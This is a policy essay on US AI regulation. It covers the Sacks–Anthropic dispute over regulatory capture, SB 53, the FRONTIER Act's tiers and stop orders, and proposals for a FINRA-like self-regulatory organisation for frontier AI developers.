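The best-known accusation of capture in AI came on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

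The dispute centred on Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly.

A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

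The exemption is a much better answer than the point about customers, because Anthropic could want more start-ups that build products on its models and fewer that train competing models. The exemption protects both kinds. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to grow fifty-fold before it lost the exemption. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law probably cost it little, as the theory of capture would predict. But any advantage this gave Anthropic was over other very large companies.

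Anthropic had also been cautious about an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for many models that cost over $100 million to develop. Amodei told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He later said that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and soon outdated, KQED reported in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A company that wanted regulation to keep out rivals might have favored the rigid tests.

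Sacks's claim about a "frenzy" of state laws is harder to assess. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide may have to follow many states' rules, some of which don't exempt small companies. If thirty states each require $150,000 in legal work, the total is $4.5 million, close to the cost in the first example. That is a real problem, but Sacks can't blame Anthropic for it without showing that Anthropic caused those other laws, and its support for SB 53 doesn't show that.

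When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, Kahn reports. Amodei also said that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

### Where the argument is strongest

Size thresholds can go out of date. Ball expects the cost of reaching a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. A model that costs $100 million today might then cost $10 million next year, and a threshold fixed at today's capabilities would begin to cover companies with a tenth of the budget. Altman's preferred threshold has this weakness. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. A revenue threshold like SB 53's is closer to that approach, and a company that has just crossed it could pay a $5 million bill using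 1 per cent of its revenue.

Computing costs keep most companies from developing frontier models, with or without regulation. Altman told the 2023 hearing that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models "just because of the resources required", according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. The fixed-cost argument is stronger in markets that are cheap to enter, such as software for hiring or tutoring, where compliance could easily be a new company's largest expense.

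Many large companies have opposed binding rules, which also counts against the general argument that regulation protects them. If binding rules reliably protected large companies, the companies should usually want them. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI weakly regulated or unregulated.

Even a rule that protects incumbents may be worth having. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules.

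Suppose an AI rule costs companies $500 million in total and drives enough small rivals out of business that customers pay $300 million more. If the rule prevents $2 billion in expected harm, the public is $1.2 billion better off, even if the largest companies keep all of the extra $300 million and lobbied for the rule to get it. If it prevents only $600 million in harm, the loss of competition turns a $100 million net benefit into a $200 million net loss. Exempting small companies might make the rule worthwhile again, provided they cause little of the harm.

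The motives of the rule's supporters are not part of this calculation, but they do affect how much anyone should trust the $2 billion estimate, which may have come from a company that wants the rule. Legislators can ask smaller rivals and independent researchers to check the estimate.

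## The case for binding rules set by government

Supporters of binding rules mostly accept that AI companies know their own systems best, but they object that the companies also decide how much risk everyone else has to live with. On 16 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The other signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. All 20 organisations wanted the government to set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, require independent audits and leave states free to add stricter rules.

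Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made the same general case that month. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) discusses the need to make AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. His *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) argues that the White House accord did not settle the matter because it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

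### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But victims might recover only a fifth of their losses in court, because some can't trace the damage to a particular model and others can't afford to sue. Installing the safeguard would then save the developer only $10 million in expected damages, leaving it $20 million worse off.

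Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) accuses AI companies of externalising risk onto society. The nonprofit was mainly concerned with harm that AI systems were already doing to people's rights, but the same reasoning applies to a catastrophe.

Stricter liability could also fix the problem in the example, because the safeguard would pay for itself if victims recovered at least 60 per cent of their losses. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two remedies in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). Regulation works better when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when the company would often escape a lawsuit. Liability costs less to run, since courts act only after something has gone wrong, and it works better when the company understands the risk much better than a regulator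 does. Frontier AI meets the conditions for both remedies, which fits Shavell's conclusion that societies should usually use them together.

### Competition between developers

A company that wants to be careful may not be able to afford it. Suppose two developers each choose between testing a new model thoroughly and rushing it out, with these profits for the first company:

| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival rushes |
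|---|---|---|
| **Company tests thoroughly** | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| **Company rushes** | $10 billion | $6 billion |

Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and make $6 billion each. They would have made $8 billion each if both had tested. A promise to test doesn't help much, because each company gains $2 billion by breaking it while the other keeps its word. A law requiring tests helps if breaking it costs a company more than $2 billion.

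Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* warns of a "race to the bottom" and calls for an enforceable agreement on uniform standards. Such a race also gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the proposal but expects voluntary limits to reward "whoever ignores them".

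Fauchet thinks the same is true of countries, so American rules would be "symbolic at best" if China and Europe followed different ones. That goes too far, because an American law would cover most of the race. As Ramos points out in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, a handful of American companies dominate the AI frontier. But the law would become harder to defend if foreign rivals caught up while American companies waited for test results.

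### Verification and accountability

Most claims about a model's safety come from the company that built it. According to ARI's letter, companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and neither legislators nor the public can tell whether companies keep their own commitments. An outside evaluator who works by invitation sees only what the company chooses to show. A law can give evaluators a right of access to records and staff, and penalize companies that lie to evaluators.

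Even with perfect information, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may be the best person to estimate that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, but has no special authority to decide that this risk is acceptable for people who will never use the model. Legislators have a better claim to make that decision, because voters can remove them. This is the best answer to the argument from expertise, because it holds even if the companies are the experts.

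In practice, elections hold governments only loosely accountable for AI rules. Few people choose a candidate because of AI policy, unelected officials write most of the detailed rules, and people in other countries have no vote on the American rules that affect them. Still, the public has even less say over a company's board.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026) add in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. This argument is weaker, because a law could reassure people without making AI much safer.

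### Principles as a substitute for law

Before companies promised specific safety tests, many of them published ethical principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies for "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" (2019). Critics suspected ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to look responsible and avert binding law, without changing conduct. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, uses the word "techwashing" for corporate guidelines that nobody outside the company enforces, in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?*

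Ben Wagner's "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" (2018) argued that ethics had become the easy option for companies that wanted to avoid law. A company can also pick the principles that suit it from different frameworks. Wagner did not reject ethics altogether, and proposed ways to tell serious ethics work from a substitute for law. A company doing serious work involves outsiders early and regularly, has independent oversight, and explains how decisions are made and why it chose its standards. It also explains how its principles relate to existing law and doesn't treat human rights as optional.

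The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 members of the expert group that wrote the European Union's AI ethics guidelines. He helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and systems that score citizens. In a newspaper article in April 2019, he reported that other members, many of them from industry, had objected to the phrase, and that the final guidelines used only the term "critical concerns". He concluded that industry was using ethical debate to delay or prevent real regulation.

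The European Union passed the AI Act five years later, and it bans some kinds of social scoring. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, though they may have delayed it, and they probably gave legislators some of their vocabulary. The Act leaves out military AI, the subject of one of Metzinger's red lines.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, was more worried about who defines the problem. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* quotes his 2019 article in *Nature*, in which he accepts that companies' input is essential but says they can't keep their power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". For example, a company that sells hiring software might fund research on how to measure bias in it. Even if the research were excellent and the company never saw a draft, after ten years there would be many experts on measuring bias and few on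 whether employers should use such software at all. A legislator who asked for advice would mostly hear about measurement. Benkler proposes public funding for independent research and a requirement that companies share enough data for others to hold them accountable.

Elettra Bietti replied to some of these critics in "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" (2020). Bietti agreed that companies use the language of ethics for their own ends, but argued that critics who treat all ethics as a front make a similar mistake by also reducing moral philosophy to public relations. People need moral reasoning to say what is wrong with a company's conduct, and to judge whether a proposed law is any better.

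Both sides can be right because they mostly address different things. Wagner and Metzinger object to principles that take the place of enforcement, while Bietti defends ethics as a way of thinking, which legislators need when they try to write "acceptable risk" into a statute.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. As introduced, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

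A developer's duties grow with its size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun or finished training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The Commerce Department reviews incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | An auditor that the company hires, every year |
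| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Submit to an outside assessment of whether the plan is good enough | A verifier that the government licenses and the company hires, at least every six months |

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, even a bad one, while the licensed verifier checks whether the plan reduces risk to an acceptable level, including the risk from models that the company uses only internally. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits, mostly to its developer and paying customers, and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even though most of the victims might never have used it. It would fail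 under a moral view that forbids imposing such a risk on strangers for profit.

Critics of regulation say that agencies lack the staff for work like this. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), Wheeler agrees that existing agencies lack the right culture, structure and personnel. He proposes a more agile approach, probably through a new agency. The FRONTIER Act gets around part of the problem, because private verifiers can pay market salaries. But the Commerce Department would have only 180 days to write the minimum requirements for companies' plans and the licensing rules for verifiers, and it would need staff who can tell a good testing method from a bad one.

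Letting companies choose their verifiers also brings back the worry about friendly auditors. The bill bans conflicts of interest, and a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without that protection, few firms might be willing to take the job, but having it gives them one less reason to be careful.

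Another common objection is that technology changes faster than statutes. The bill requires the Commerce Department to review its requirements for companies' plans annually, which helps. The thresholds are a bigger problem, because the department may raise them but not lower them. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover it. The revenue tests also leave a gap, since a company that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but not yet sold anything would be in the lowest tier, with no outside audit.

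### Corrections, stop orders and penalties

A verifier that finds a weakness recommends a correction, and the company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, which the company must include in its own report to the Commerce Department. The bill itself would penalise a company that fails to answer, but not one that answers and then rejects the recommendation. The detailed regulations might fill that gap.

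If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order halting its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without warning if the danger were urgent enough. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

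Breaking most of the bill's reporting and verification rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, much less than the $2 billion a company gained by rushing in the earlier example. The government would need to prove six such violations for fines alone to make rushing unprofitable. It could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which is probably the more serious threat. Defying a stop order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

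### State law and the other bills

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how organisations use AI, and their attorneys general could sue under the federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years. The bill they introduced sets no end date for preemption.

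In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a press release from Trahan's office, the sponsors defend preemption as a way to give developers one clear standard. In its letter, ARI instead asks Congress for a federal minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act's stop orders and licensed verifiers go well beyond California's requirement to publish safety protocols, so preemption might make the rules stricter at first. The drawback would come later, if the federal law became outdated and states could not respond.

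According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators in September wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a bill from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets maximum fines. A large developer could still pay Warner's minimum for a full year, $36.5 million, without much trouble.

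On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it by objecting (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees after its introduction on 23 July (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). OpenAI supports it (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

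### Government abuse of power over AI

A government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use it to threaten companies whose politics it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave a concrete reason for this fear. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it typically reserves for foreign companies it considers a security threat.

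Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

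Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's work on AI ethics, sees the Pentagon's dispute with an AI company over its safety limits as a reason for more law. Democracies should not have to rely on a private company to insist on basic limits, and a statute could ban mass surveillance no matter who builds the model. An opponent of regulation could argue that officials who punished the company for its limits should not get more power over AI. But the Pentagon punished it without any general AI statute, so refusing to pass one would not prevent officials from doing so again.

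The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against abuse. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and notify Congress within three days of any order. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon gave a different reason. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does little to constrain what the government itself does with AI.

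The provisional orders are the weakest point. The president can fire the secretary at will, and no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the company argued that the law was unconstitutional. A president could therefore take a company's main product off the market for six weeks on little evidence. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Anthropic's own draft bill would make the government prove the danger to a court before blocking a model, which protects companies better but could delay action by days in an emergency. Congress could instead let the secretary act at once and require a judge to review the evidence within a week.

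## The proposal for an industry body supervised by government

A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) lets industry experts write detailed rules while the government keeps the power to approve, change or enforce them. Most proposals for an AI version copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### How FINRA works

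A brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, writes that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA writes rules on how brokers treat customers, keep records and supervise their staff. When it proposes changing a rule, the public can comment and the SEC must approve the change, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or ban them permanently. A broker who disagrees with a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

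A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, a heavier penalty than the damage to its reputation that a company risks by breaking the White House accord. Thomas's main argument for an AI version is that every frontier developer would face the same rules, so none would lose customers by testing more carefully than its rivals. Congress could also exempt the body from antitrust law, which might otherwise stop rivals from agreeing to delay their products.

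### The AI version in 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the idea in April. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already included every major developer except xAI, would serve as the SRO.

In June the government gave companies a reason to want written rules and a right of appeal. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the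 government had overreacted.

Google adopted Thomas's structure that month. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company was following its own safety plan, and each company would attest before a major release that it had done so. Audits against common standards would come later. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), so the first stage was probably meant to be closer to the White House accord than to FINRA.

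Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he says he expects AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain within a few years. Under his plan, developers would share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Taking part would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective. After that, models would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", Hassabis writes in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE.

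Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said it was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had all praised Hassabis's proposal.

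The plan has made little further progress. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September the companies signed the voluntary accord, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Hassabis had wanted the body he proposed to be running by the end of the year, but as of early December neither Congress nor the White House has created one. The White House task force could still revive the idea.

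The industry body could start without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government sponsor agreements between companies, to set up a voluntary body with protection from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that follow the body's standards. Congress would still have to pass a law to make every developer join.

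### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed instead

Anthropic and OpenAI also published frameworks in June, and both gave the central role to a government body.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main institution** | An industry-funded body under a federal agency | A government agency | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department |
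| **Who checks** | Outside auditors, who report confidentially | An independent evaluator, who publishes a review | CAISI before release, once it has the capacity, and outside auditors every year |
| **Power over releases** | At first, companies only attest that they followed their plans | The agency could block releases, possibly only through a court | CAISI recommends changes but cannot block a release |

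In its framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that there should be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the options it sets out, an agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed a problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on listed violations. These include missing reports, an evaluator who was unqualified or had too little access, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model is too dangerous.

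If Congress limited the agency to the listed violations, the agency could not act when a qualified evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, even if its own staff disagreed. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. But under its proposal the developer would still decide whether to release each model, so it could release one that CAISI thought dangerous, as long as it published CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

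OpenAI wanted a federal framework to preempt state laws on the same risks, but Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed, including on a body that could limit access to dangerous models. This agreement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June framework, unless Altman had changed his mind.

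### Who counts as a member

Thomas (2026) expanded the proposal at the end of July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, accepting that industry could capture an SRO but arguing that careful design is the best defence.

Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the industry body. Members would pay its costs and vote for its board, so incumbents would want to set the threshold in their own favour. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency set and update the threshold. Google proposes the same starting threshold, but would let either a federal standards institute or the FARO itself write the test that replaces it. Letting the FARO write the test is a mistake, because existing members would help decide which of their rivals the rules cover.

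Open-weight models need separate treatment because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. These models also compete with the products that most members sell, so members would gain from rules that made the models hard to use. Thomas proposes that the agency write the rules for open-weight models, test the models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass.

Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies could offer a foreign company's closed model only after the SRO had certified it. Thomas has good security reasons for excluding Chinese companies from American tests of hacking tools. But an industry body would control when its members' foreign competitors could enter the market, and the members would profit from any delay.

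### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas wants a similar balance for AI, with independent governors outnumbering industry governors by two or three. In April he proposed a seat for every member company, but by July he preferred that the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors. This would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favour it.

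The small majority of public governors on a board like FINRA's doesn't provide much protection. If all 10 industry governors voted together, they would need only two of the 12 public governors to win. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy also warn of "composition drift", in which public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities.

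Thomas's method of choosing independent governors is riskier. A candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but on a board like FINRA's, five industry governors could block anyone they expected to be too strict. Dropping the industry vote and keeping the agency's power to veto candidates would fix this, although it would give politicians more influence.

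Thomas also worries about politicians. He writes that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Only the SRO's board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

Google would put both independent directors and industry representatives on the board, but doesn't specify which group should have the majority. Hassabis wants a board of independent technical experts. Thomas thinks good judgement and a willingness to challenge companies matter more than scientific fame, which seems right, since the staff would do the technical work. Choosing board members this way would also make independent ones easier to find, because much of the expertise on frontier AI is now inside the companies.

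### Who may change the rules

Thomas expects an SRO without outside pressure to write only the minimum the law requires. He would let the supervising agency request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. Existing agencies have parts of this power. The federal energy regulator can order the body that oversees the electricity grid to propose a standard, but Thomas says it can't impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of any SRO it supervises.

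The agency would also have to approve every new rule. This guards against capture by industry, but it gives a hostile administration a way to rewrite the rules for political reasons. Thomas would therefore limit the subjects on which the agency could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes.

Small technical changes may be easier to abuse. In April, Thomas proposed that updates to tests take effect immediately, as FINRA's minor changes do, and that the agency be able to suspend them afterwards. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. If the SRO switched to a harder test on which the same model scored 50 per cent, the developer would no longer need the safeguards, even though the text of the rule had not changed. An agency without its own technical staff might not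 notice that the new test had weakened the rule.

### Who pays

Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of a good AI engineer. At that rate, a staff of 200 would cost $200 million a year, which the industry could easily afford, given that frontier models cost billions of dollars to train.

In April Thomas wanted developers to pay fees directly. By July he preferred a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Users of foreign and open-weight models on American computers would contribute too, and no single developer could threaten the SRO's budget by withholding its fee. This protection is incomplete because some of the largest computing providers, including Google, also develop frontier models. Thomas would have Congress set a minimum and maximum for the levy, and the agency would approve the SRO's budget.

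Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that disliked its rating could go to another agency, whereas a developer could not leave a compulsory self-regulatory organization. Their remedy is still worth considering. They would use only non-industry money to define what counts as "safe" and "tested", and have companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would cost the public little, because writing definitions is much cheaper than running the tests.

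### Who enforces

Under Thomas's plan, the SRO's inspectors would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests. If a company disputed a finding, the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy with the company, and formal hearings would be rare. The company could appeal to the SRO's board, the agency and then a federal court.

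Thomas thinks members will want strict enforcement because each rule costs some companies more than others, so someone always gains when a rival has to comply. That could work while the companies are competing for customers. But Thomas expects the SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, and they would deal with each other for years. A company that pushed for a harsh penalty against a rival might later face one itself, so the members could easily stop seeking penalties against each other.

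The agency's power to act directly against members is the best safeguard against this. Thomas expects the SRO to handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the agency saves its resources for large fines and suspending models. Congress would also require the SRO to enforce its rules and let the agency punish it for failing to do so. The safety officers who sign off on each company's tests might need a personal licence from the SRO, which would give them a professional reason to resist pressure from their employer.

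Secrecy would make weak enforcement harder to spot. Under Google's proposal, companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and the report would then go confidentially to the FARO. Some details must stay secret, because describing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Anthropic's approach is better on this point because evaluators would publish their conclusions and leave out only the sensitive details.

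### The constitutional objection

American courts restrict Congress's power to hand public authority to private bodies. Thomas deals with this by letting the agency approve every rule and hear appeals against penalties.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, thinks FINRA is unconstitutional. Zac Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. Morgan also thinks the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises executive power. Thomas regards the SRO's independence as protection against political interference, but Morgan considers it a reason to strike the SRO down.

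Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy is more optimistic in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Hoefer concludes that an AI body would need real government review before serious penalties took effect. That is probably the safest design, but higher courts could still side with Morgan. Waiting for review would also slow the SRO in an emergency, when a dangerous model might need to come off the market within hours.

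If the courts rejected the model, Congress could give a government agency many of the same advantages. Thomas concedes that, in theory, an agency could take its funding from industry, hire outside the normal pay scales and write rules faster, but he doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million. However, OpenAI has already proposed flexible hiring and competitive pay at CAISI in its framework, and bank regulators show that an agency can run on industry fees. The argument for an SRO therefore depends more on what Congress is likely to do than on any inherent advantage over a government agency.

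### Newcomers and the narrow remit

Thomas does not think an SRO would keep out new competitors, because compliance costs are tiny compared with the cost of building a frontier model. He also wants start-ups that build such models to be members, so that they have a vote. These are good answers to worries about fees and paperwork, but weaker ones to the worry that rules will suit the incumbents' methods. Suppose the SRO required a particular way of monitoring a model's reasoning that worked for every current member. A newcomer whose model reasoned differently might have to redesign it, however much money it had. Thomas relies on public comments to expose such rules and expects potential entrants and their investors to submit them, but this leaves out companies that have not yet been founded.

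Hoefer would have any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, which would force the SRO to show that it had not become "a cartel for the largest labs".

Other critics think the proposed bodies would cover too little. Thomas would confine the SRO to catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, excluding job losses and copyright. Google wants everyday AI handled through existing law, with some changes. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is in this way helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and does not examine jobs, privacy and inequality.

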